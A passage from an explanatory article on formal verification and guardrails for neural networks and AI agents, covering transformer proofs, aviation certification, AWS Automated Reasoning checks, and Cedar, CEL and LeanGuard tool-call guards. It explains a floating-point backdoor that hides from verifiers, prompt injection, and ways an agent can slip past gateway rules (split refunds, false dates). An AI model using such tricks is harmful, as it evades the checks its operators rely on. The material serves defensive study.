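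Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone occupy about 4 gigabytes. Computing bounds for a network with this as its only hidden layer took nearly 27 gigabytes on a single GPU. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory each needed, but it made the bounds far looser in deeper networks because the tool had to use interval arithmetic inside the divided parts. Dividing only the stored weights gave identical bounds and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Once the tool starts branching, however, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes for individual units, which neither method divides.

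### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, a design built around "attention", which determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. To calculate it, the network multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The graph of such a product is a curved surface, which is harder to enclose between flat bounds than the two straight pieces of a ReLU unit's graph.

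Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds on their product are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. When q = −1 and k = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain that the leading earlier method always used the same bound. They use the smaller one at each point. If the bounds are a and b, the smaller is a − max(0, a − b), which contains a ReLU, so they can apply existing techniques for ReLU networks. This gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks, but the tests used small models that classify text as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

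*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest transformer results. It reports the first check of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, from input to output. The check covers small changes to the numbers that represent each word, but these changes are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the original is the only text it covers. The end-to-end bounds also rely on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers double for safety without proving that this margin is enough.

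Their results on GPT-2's first layer don't depend on this estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in that layer that pick out repeated names, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences. For one head, they could prove in all 60 cases that small changes to the input would never shift its strongest attention to a different word. For the other, they could prove this in only one case. Such results may help researchers study how models work, but they don't show that a model's answers are correct.

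*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a short symbolic program. Its proofs cover the altered model's behaviour on 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that they don't verify the original GPT-2.

Llama 3, the model in the TrainVerify experiment, has 405 billion parameters, about 3,300 times as many as GPT-2 small. The possible inputs are also too numerous for any list of prompts to cover. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 20 pieces.

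### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Most of these proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so its output can depend on the hardware's precision and the order of additions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier "theoretically sound" if its bounds hold for the exact network and "practically sound" if they hold for the deployed one. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness.

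An attacker can exploit the difference. In single precision, a common floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Let

d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic d is 1, but in single precision it is 0, so it can serve as a switch. Suppose h(x) is a number between 0 and 100 that would push the network towards a wrong answer. The attacker adds the term

max(0, h(x) − 100d).

In exact arithmetic this is always 0, and a verifier finds nothing wrong. In single precision it equals h(x), and the network misbehaves.

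Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of operations, and misled every verifier they tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the result would still describe the network as computed with exact arithmetic. Verifying the deployed network means covering every order in which the hardware might add the numbers, and this order can change between runs on parallel hardware. One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error engineers can bound.

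A developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident, but rounding also matters when an ordinary property only just holds. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could score points for proving a property and another for "refuting" it. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and only an exact violation there could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully settle borderline cases, because the fixed version also rounds.

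### Faulty verifiers and retrained networks

Verifiers also have bugs. To look for them, VNN-COMP includes 100 SAT problems with known answers, translated into networks. The organisers penalised SuperSimple for 14 answers on these problems and CORA for one. Another set contains counterexamples designed to escape the usual searches. On that set, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT eight times and alpha-beta-CROWN once.

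Some penalties are for incorrect counterexamples rather than false proofs. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. Anyone can catch an incorrect counterexample by running the network on the input, whereas a false proof may go unnoticed. Vibecheck, which came second, received no penalties, although its developers had AI write it over two months, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

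A correct proof still applies to only one set of parameters. When Infer analyses a changed program, it can reuse its summaries of unchanged functions, but retraining may change every parameter in a network. A verifier might save time by reusing parts of its earlier search, but it has to prove the result again.

The developer of the six image classifiers trained for easier verification ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time, and a developer who retrained the networks would have to run all 60,000 checks again.

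### Certifying learned components in aircraft

In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study of how such proofs could help certify a neural network. ForMuLA stands for "Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance". Learning assurance is EASA's term for the work a developer does to show that errors in the training process have been found and corrected.

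The study concentrated on two of EASA's objectives, the stability of the learning algorithm and the stability of the trained model. A trained model is stable if small changes to its input don't cause large changes to its output, so local robustness is a natural way to express this property. The stability of the learning algorithm concerns what happens when the training data change, so a proof about one finished network can't establish it.

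The test case was a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last. It receives readings from several sensors over a period of time, and airlines could use its estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals. Collins also submitted three networks for this task to VNN-COMP, with three kinds of requirement:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
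- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, more signs of wear shouldn't increase the predicted life.
- "If-then" rules: when the readings are in given ranges, the estimate must be in a given range too.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, proving 45 and refuting 17. The monotonicity and if-then requirements are a better test of whether the network is correct than local robustness is. Engineers can write these requirements because each input is a physical measurement, as in ACAS Xu, although the network has hundreds of inputs and ACAS Xu has five.

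According to EASA, the study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. But they can supply only part of the evidence. A proof of robustness doesn't show, for instance, that the training data included enough flights in icy weather. A later EASA project, MLEAP, also examined whether training data represent real conditions and whether a model's performance will carry over to new data. Its examples included ACAS Xu and speech recognition for air traffic control. EASA planned to use the project's findings in writing rules for AI.

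American work also combines several kinds of evidence. In a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties approach to a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with a runway. The developer argues that the stated behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as stated, and that anything else it does is acceptably safe. Proof is most useful for the second argument, and only where someone can state the behaviour precisely. NASA (2024) has compiled a list of the evidence needed for learned components in aircraft, with preliminary suggestions for how to use it.

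### Overriding the network

Engineers often add a simple monitor that checks each of the network's commands and switches to a safe action if necessary. They then verify only the monitor and the safe action, not the network. This approach is called runtime assurance.

Suppose a network controls a car's speed as it approaches a stationary obstacle, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. Once a second, the monitor calculates whether the car could still stop in time after following the network's next command. If it could, the monitor accepts the command. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

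The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 70 metres from the obstacle, and the network outputs a command to speed up by 2 metres per second over the next second. The car would then be 49 metres away, travelling at 22 metres per second, and would need 48.4 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. A second identical command would leave the car 26 metres away at 24 metres per second, when it would need 57.6 metres to stop. The monitor blocks this command and brakes, and the car stops 0.6 metres short of the obstacle.

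The invariant is that the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, v²/10. An accepted command preserves it because the monitor has checked the result. Braking preserves it because each metre travelled under full braking reduces both distances by a metre. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be the same for a network of any size.

However, the proof assumes that the brakes work and the measured distance is accurate. That may be reasonable if a radar measures the distance. If a second neural network estimates it from a camera image, engineers again have to prove that a network interprets images of pedestrians correctly. The method also needs a safe action, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Checks on what AI agents may do with their tools follow the same principle, with refusing the request as the safe action.

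### The dispute over proof for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend guarantees of this kind to much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The car's monitor is a very small example whose world model consists of the equations for speed and distance. The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach.

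Critics reply that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules, and even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds points out that researchers still don't know what much of human RNA does, and he compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

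Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and that where details are uncertain it can allow for more possibilities than can really happen. If the car's designers don't know exactly how well the brakes work on a wet road, for example, they can assume only that the brakes slow the car by at least 4 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the monitor then has to allow 50 metres for stopping instead of 40, and the proof covers every road on which the assumption holds. But on ice the brakes might manage only 1 metre per second every second, and the car would need 200 metres. Engineers have to find such cases by experiment and experience, because the proof can't show that the assumption is wrong.

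A probabilistic guarantee has the same limitation. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of disaster in the world model is at most one in a million. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof alone can't show that the real risk is below about one in a hundred.

Defenders also argue that AI will make this work easier, because future systems should be much better at mathematics, and so at building models and finding proofs. They add that more powerful adversaries will make strong guarantees more valuable. Progress in AI mathematics supports the claim about proofs. It helps less with the world model, because a system that is better at mathematics still has to learn from experiments what an unfamiliar molecule does in the body.

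The objection is therefore strongest against broad promises, such as a guarantee that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic. It is much weaker for software and for machines designed to behave predictably. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that developers who built only such tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be unable to compete.

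## Checking a language model's answers against written rules

Amazon sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, such as those on who gets a refund or parental leave. Nobody can write a formula for a harmless answer, but many companies have already written down rules like these. The tool is part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models. AWS released a preview in December 2024 and the finished product in August 2025. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. The tool proves only that a translation of the response into formal logic follows from a similar translation of the rules.

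### From a document to logical rules

The customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and a language model turns it into variables and rules for an SMT solver. This translation is called autoformalization, and it is one of the two obstacles Byron Cook named. Cook and his colleagues at AWS presented their method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, November 2025). A later version (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives more detail.

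The tool splits the document into passages, and the model writes variables and rules for each one. If the result contains malformed logic, the tool sends the error back to the model to fix. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so the tool then merges variables with similar meanings. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists the types a variable can have: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. Each variable also has a description in ordinary language, which the models later use to match people's words to the variable.

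Suppose a company has three rules about study leave:

1. Employees who have worked here for at least 24 months and have their manager's approval can take study leave.
2. Employees who have worked here for less than 24 months can't take it.
3. Employees without their manager's approval can't take it.

The variables are "months" (a whole number), "approved" and "eligible" (both true or false). Rule 1 becomes "if months ≥ 24 and approved, then eligible". The other two rules are still needed because "if" doesn't mean "only if" in logic. With rule 1 alone, an employee with 18 months' service might or might not be eligible, so the solver couldn't reject a wrong answer.

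### Checking an answer

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. For each claim, the solver then searches for a situation that fits the rules and premises but makes the claim false, and for another that makes it true. In the table, three employees ask whether they can take study leave, and the chatbot tells each one "yes".

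| What the employee says | Premises | Can "eligible" be false? | Can "eligible" be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' service, manager has approved | months = 36, approved | No (rule 1) | Yes | Valid |
| 18 months' service, manager has approved | months = 18, approved | Yes | No (rule 2) | Invalid |
| Three years' service | months = 36 | Yes, without approval | Yes, with approval | Satisfiable |

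For the last employee, the tool returns both situations, with and without approval. The chatbot can use them to correct its answer to "yes, if your manager approves".

AWS's documentation lists four more types of finding:

- "Impossible" means that the premises contradict each other or the rules, or that the rules themselves conflict.
- "Translation ambiguous" means that the language models disagreed about what the text means.
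- "No translations" means that some or all of the text didn't match any variable.
- "Too complex" means that the text or the rules exceeded the tool's limits.

An and colleagues got an "impossible" finding when they tested Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and gives exceptions later. The language model wrote one rule that refused these passengers a refund and another that granted one to anybody denied boarding. The rules conflicted for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. The tool identified the two rules, so a person could correct them.

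### Where the guarantee stops

The solver's part of the work is sound, and the solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, which brings the price to $32.50, or $35.75 with 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers "no".

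But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents. Anyone who uses them gets only a 25% discount, so the fee rises to $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee, leaving $23.125 to pay in cash. The total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so the visitor can afford it. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both considered the credits, dismissed them because of the smaller discount, and approved the chatbot's answer.

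The translations have no such guarantee. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a case in which "2 years" of service becomes 2 months. A similar mistake could turn 30 weeks into 30 months, and the tool would then approve study leave for someone who has been at the company for about seven months. The rules can be wrong too. If the language model had missed the need for a manager's approval, the tool would label the third answer in the table "valid".

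The tool also ignores anything that doesn't match a variable. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The tool will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the customer's application has to check for that warning.

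To reduce translation mistakes, the tool has three language models translate each answer separately and uses the solver to compare the meanings of the translations. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the same conclusion. By default, all three must agree, and otherwise the tool reports "translation ambiguous". This check can't catch a mistake that all three models make. It also applies only to the answers, so the customer has to read and test the rules to find mistakes in them.

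AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* argues against using one language model to judge another, because one probabilistic system can't give a formal guarantee about another. That is true, but AWS's tool also relies on language models to translate both the rules and the answers into logic. Its real advantage is that it shows the translated claim and the rules that decided each verdict, so a person can check them.

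### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the main test that An and colleagues published, the tool recognised about 15 of every 100 correct answers, not the 99 that most people would expect from that claim.

The announcement doesn't define accuracy. The closest published figure is for what An and colleagues call soundness:

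soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked).

Soundness here is a percentage, not an absolute guarantee, and it depends heavily on how many answers the tool approves at all.

An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents, with human-written answers. They made wrong answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. The resulting test set had 377 valid answers and 186 others, including some to questions the documents don't answer. They tested each answer three times, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

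| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The tool wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. It approved 10 of the 558 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 1.8%, and 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%. About one in 18 of its 179 approvals was therefore wrong.

A tool that approved nothing would score 100% for soundness, and one that approved everything would still score 67% on this test. An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise its soundness score by abstaining, so they also report recall. They chose to measure soundness this way because customers wanted to know how likely any given request was to receive a wrong approval. A company can send unapproved answers to a member of staff, but these would include most of the correct answers.

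Approvals may be more reliable in practice, since a third of the answers in the test were wrong and a good chatbot makes fewer mistakes. If 90% of its answers were correct and the two rates stayed the same, about one approval in 76 would be wrong. But the rates may well change, because An and colleagues made their wrong answers mechanically and accept that language models' real mistakes could be different.

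They also compared the tool with language models that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's tool, all three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| AWS's tool, two of three must agree | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| AWS's tool, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judges, all three must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |

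When it used a single translation, AWS's tool was only slightly better than the three judges at rejecting wrong answers, and it approved slightly fewer valid ones. Much of its strictness therefore comes from requiring multiple translations to agree, not from the solver alone. Newer models would probably be better at both judging and translating.

Correcting the rules by hand helps more. For Ryanair's refund policy, the tool at first approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 others. After several hours of manual corrections, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the others. The test was small, and the people who corrected the rules had already seen about two thirds of its questions. Some of the problems were in the policy itself, which offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who wait and then travel can claim one. The airline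 has to decide what it meant, because no translator can settle that.

The tool's feedback can also help a chatbot improve its answers. Using policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a language model revise every answer the tool didn't rate "valid". After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. The same tool gave the feedback and the final verdict, so the increase doesn't show that all the newly approved answers were right. On the ConditionalQA questions, the share rose only from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Fourteen of these questions couldn't be answered from the documents, and the tool approved an answer to one of them, compared with nine when language-model judges gave the feedback.

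AWS still advertises the 99% figure, most recently in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to "unambiguous translations", which leaves out the step most likely to fail.

### Right verdicts from wrong translations

A customer can test the rules by asking questions with known answers, but a wrong translation may still produce the right verdict. Suppose the language model turns "at least 24 months" into "more than 24 months" in rule 1. An employee with three years' service and a manager's approval still gets the correct result. The mistake shows up only in a test at exactly 24 months, where no rule now applies and the correct answer "yes" comes back as "satisfiable".

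In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AWS, used Z3 to compare 950 language-model translations of 197 benchmark problems with reference translations. In 260 cases, the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but had a different meaning. This isn't an error rate for Bedrock, since the problems came from a benchmark and the researchers excluded translations that didn't run. A different meaning may also be a reasonable reading of an unclear problem.

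The solver's verdict doesn't reveal such an incorrect translation, so Singh and colleagues trained a language model to tell incorrect translations from correct ones. Their model scores a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 96% of the time. The figure for a vote among five sampled translations is 86%, which suggests that agreement between translations is useful evidence but far from proof.

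Since the launch, AWS has added features that help customers test and revise their policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes a feature that generates test questions from the customer's document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) describes a process that works out what changes would make a policy pass its tests, and another that rewrites unclear descriptions of variables. The customer approves each change. These features save work, but a policy that passes all its tests may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover, especially if the software has adjusted the policy to pass them.

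Other features help people inspect the rules themselves. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes references that let reviewers compare each rule with the passage it came from. The solver can also generate situations that the rules allow, and AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends starting with these. The customer decides whether each situation could happen, much as IAM Access Analyzer users judge findings one at a time.

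Even two perfect translations wouldn't rule out a misleading answer. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people often draw conclusions that don't logically follow from a statement. If an employee is eligible for study leave, then "you can have study leave or a pay rise" is logically true, but the employee may well expect a choice between them. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for such misleading statements, because the models' inferences tend to match people's.

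### Using the checks

Automated Reasoning checks run only in "detect mode", which means they return findings and the customer's application decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. An and colleagues count every result except "valid" as a rejection. An application that blocks only "invalid" answers would show many more correct answers, but it would also show wrong ones that the tool couldn't settle. The 99% figure therefore wouldn't apply to that application.

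The tool works only in English, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. It does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in a text. It also needs clear rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with one section of a document, since ten well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones. For long documents, AWS suggests first having a language model rewrite the text as "if-then" rules, but warns that the model may invent rules or drop exceptions.

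The customer stories all come from AWS and its partners. AWS and the consulting firm PwC developed a way for electricity companies to check their plans for power cuts against their own policies. Amazon's delivery business uses the tool to review designs for vehicle charging points, and AWS reports that this has reduced about eight hours of comparing documents to minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each proposal and extracts values such as cable sizes, the solver compares them with the rules, and engineers make the final decisions. The extracted values are still uncertain, although AWS describes the results as free of "probabilistic uncertainty".

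In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) put Bedrock's rules in the prompt of an AI agent that answers financial questions, which raised the agent's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%. No solver checks the agent's answers against the rules, even though the "VER" in the name stands for "verified".

Bedrock's checks seem to have had no independent evaluation, and outsiders can't repeat AWS's main test because its modified questions aren't public. The closest outside evidence comes from *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), which reports tests of a similar IBM system with four open-weight language models. The models extracted the facts of each case, and a solver applied the rules. On airline baggage fees, three of the models reached 94% to 100% accuracy this way, whereas none exceeded 38% when it read the rules and worked out the fee itself.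 On income tax, all four scored 31% with the solver and at most 10% without it. The identical scores suggest that the main fault was in the translated rules, which all four shared.

The solver made almost no difference on questions about conduct at work, where the models scored 93% to 97% with it and 95% or 96% without. A typical rule was "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol". The logic of that rule is trivial. The difficult part is judging from a description whether someone has broken it, and the language model has to do that with or without the solver.

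## Limiting what AI agents may do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that issue refunds or send email. A chatbot may mislead a customer, but an agent can also pay out money by mistake before anyone notices. Nobody can prove how a large model will behave, so several companies put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools and prove properties of the checkpoint's rules. This is the same approach as the car monitor, which checks each command regardless of how the network produced it.

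The model in an AI agent can only output text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a separate program makes the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to treat the model as untrusted and to check every call before the program makes it. Instructions in the prompt are a weaker safeguard because prompt injection can make the model ignore them. A person could approve each call instead, but people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them carefully. Limiting the agent to a fixed sequence of steps is safer, but it gives up the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

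### A refund request at the gateway

AWS announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, in December 2025. The feature was still in preview the following month, according to S&P Global (2026), and AWS has since released it. The launch announcement from Amazon gives the example of a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. An administrator writes the rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar. A simplified result might be:

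```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 1000 };
```

The gateway, which is the checkpoint, refuses any call that no policy permits. This one policy therefore allows refunds of up to $1,000 and blocks larger ones. Suppose a customer asks for $1,200 back:

1. The model outputs a call to ProcessRefund with the order number and a refund amount of 1,200.
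2. The call goes to the gateway, which also receives the user's identity from a login token that the model can't alter.
3. The Cedar engine tests whether 1,200 is at most 1,000. It isn't, so no policy permits the call, and the gateway refuses it.
4. The refund tool never runs. The agent can offer a smaller refund or pass the customer to a person.

A hidden instruction in the customer's message might make the model ignore the limit, but the gateway would still compare the same two numbers. David Richardson, who runs AgentCore, told VentureBeat that AWS put the policy outside the agent because of such attacks. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the policies would always block.

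### Checking the rules in advance

AgentCore checks a translated policy in two stages. First, it generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and Cedar's validator confirms that the policy refers to real tools and inputs. Cedar Analysis then turns the policy into a formula and looks for signs of a mistake, such as a policy that permits everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a policy mistakenly uses "and" instead of "or", so it permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible. Another policy permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order.

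When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the analysis also checks how they interact. Suppose one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, a property Amazon has proved for its model of the engine. The permit policy therefore has no effect, and AgentCore rejects the set and describes the conflict.

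The analysis can also compare an old set of policies with a new one. In an AWS example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy more permissive, even though it looks like a restriction, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

If a language model wrote $10,000 instead of $1,000, none of these checks would catch the error, because the policy would still refer to a real tool, permit some refunds and refuse others, and create no conflicts. A person has to read the translation to find such mistakes, as with the rules behind Automated Reasoning checks.

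### Harmful calls that the rules permit

Even with the correct limit, an agent can refund the $1,200 order in two payments of $600. The gateway permits both because Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To stop the second payment, the refund tool would have to keep its own running total, or some other trusted program would have to supply the total to the gateway.

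Some rules also depend on facts that the model supplies. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model provides that date when it calls the tool. If the model gives last week's date for a two-year-old order, the gateway will permit the refund. A careful developer would have the tool look up the real date. The refund amount is less of a problem, because the tool pays the amount that the gateway checked.

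In a blog post, Marc Brooker of AWS shows a similar refund policy and writes that "No errant prompt, context, or memory can bypass this policy" (Brooker, 2026). A prompt can't change the policy, but it can change the information the model sends to the gateway. The guarantee also covers only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent that can run commands on a computer might reach the same data another way.

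### Google's verifier for rules that AI writes

Google is concerned that agents increasingly write the rules themselves. An agent may adjust a rule until it passes every existing test, but the rule may still get other cases wrong. In August 2026 Google released a verification framework, which uses the Z3 solver, for its Common Expression Language (CEL). Developers use CEL to write short conditions that determine, for example, which programs may run on a cluster of servers.

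Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who assumes that every request uses either a high or a low port number:

request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

The symbol "||" means "or". To test whether the expression is true of every request, the solver looks for a port that makes both halves false. Any port from 81 to 1,024 does, including 443, which secure websites use. The framework reports 81 as its counterexample.

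Another example compares two versions of a rule. The original allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. An agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443". CEL applies "and" before "or", so the new version also allows port 443 outside production. A test suite that tried both ports only in production would miss the difference.

Developers can also state a requirement that a whole policy must meet. In Google's example, the policy must refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The policy's first line admits privileged programs to production without checking either condition, so the framework returns an example of a request that the policy allows in violation of the requirement. This kind of check could catch the $10,000 mistake if someone stated the correct limit separately.

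Google promises that every violation the framework reports is real. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the framework can't model, it returns "Inconclusive". For some deeply nested data, the framework searches only to a depth that the developer sets, so it may miss violations beyond that depth.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

LeanGuard, a research system from November 2026, records an agent's calls, and its rules can depend on earlier ones. A rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change it only once. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, LeanGuard can refuse a request to spend 70 more. It also takes facts, such as who owns an order, from the company's database rather than from the model.

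Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe three kinds of rules. Permissions (P) allow a type of call, requirements (R) add conditions, and prohibitions (F) rule calls out. The system allows a call exactly when

(P₁ or P₂ or …) and (R₁ and R₂ and …) and not (F₁ or F₂ or …),

and no rule has failed because of missing or malformed data. The researchers wrote the checking program in Lean and proved that, for every policy and every history, it allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate logical definition of the policy. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the system doesn't need a new proof for each call. The theorem doesn't show that the policy is a good one. It also assumes that the database facts are accurate and that every important call goes through LeanGuard.

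The researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On τ²-bench, the agents served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. A language model drafted 45 rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. One version of LeanGuard only blocked forbidden calls, while another also showed the agent which rule it had broken and how to fix the problem. On DTap, attackers tried to make the agents misbehave, either by instructing them directly or by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

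| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that ran and changed something | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |

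The zeros follow from the theorem, so the more useful result is how little the guard reduced task completion on τ²-bench. When LeanGuard explained its refusals, the drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. When it gave no explanation, the drop was probably not due to chance, and agents often repeated the call it had just refused. The effect also varied between models. The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with explanations, compared with 77.7% without a guard.

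On DTap, the guard reduced the completion of ordinary tasks much more, because the researchers let the agents read data but not change it. Most ordinary tasks that required changes therefore failed, as did attacks that required them. The phone company's tasks are a fairer test, since they rarely required changes. Agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard, while the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%.

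LeanGuard can also search for a permitted call close to the one it refused, and prove that the policy allows the new call. In the budget example, it could reduce the request from 70 units to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. When the researchers replayed the refused calls, LeanGuard found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 that had failed because of a wrong value. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions during the tests.

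A guard on tool calls does little to stop an agent from writing harmful text. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks meant to make the agent's reply harmful succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. In the medical tasks, an agent could give a manipulated diagnosis or ignore a patient's allergies without making any forbidden tool call.

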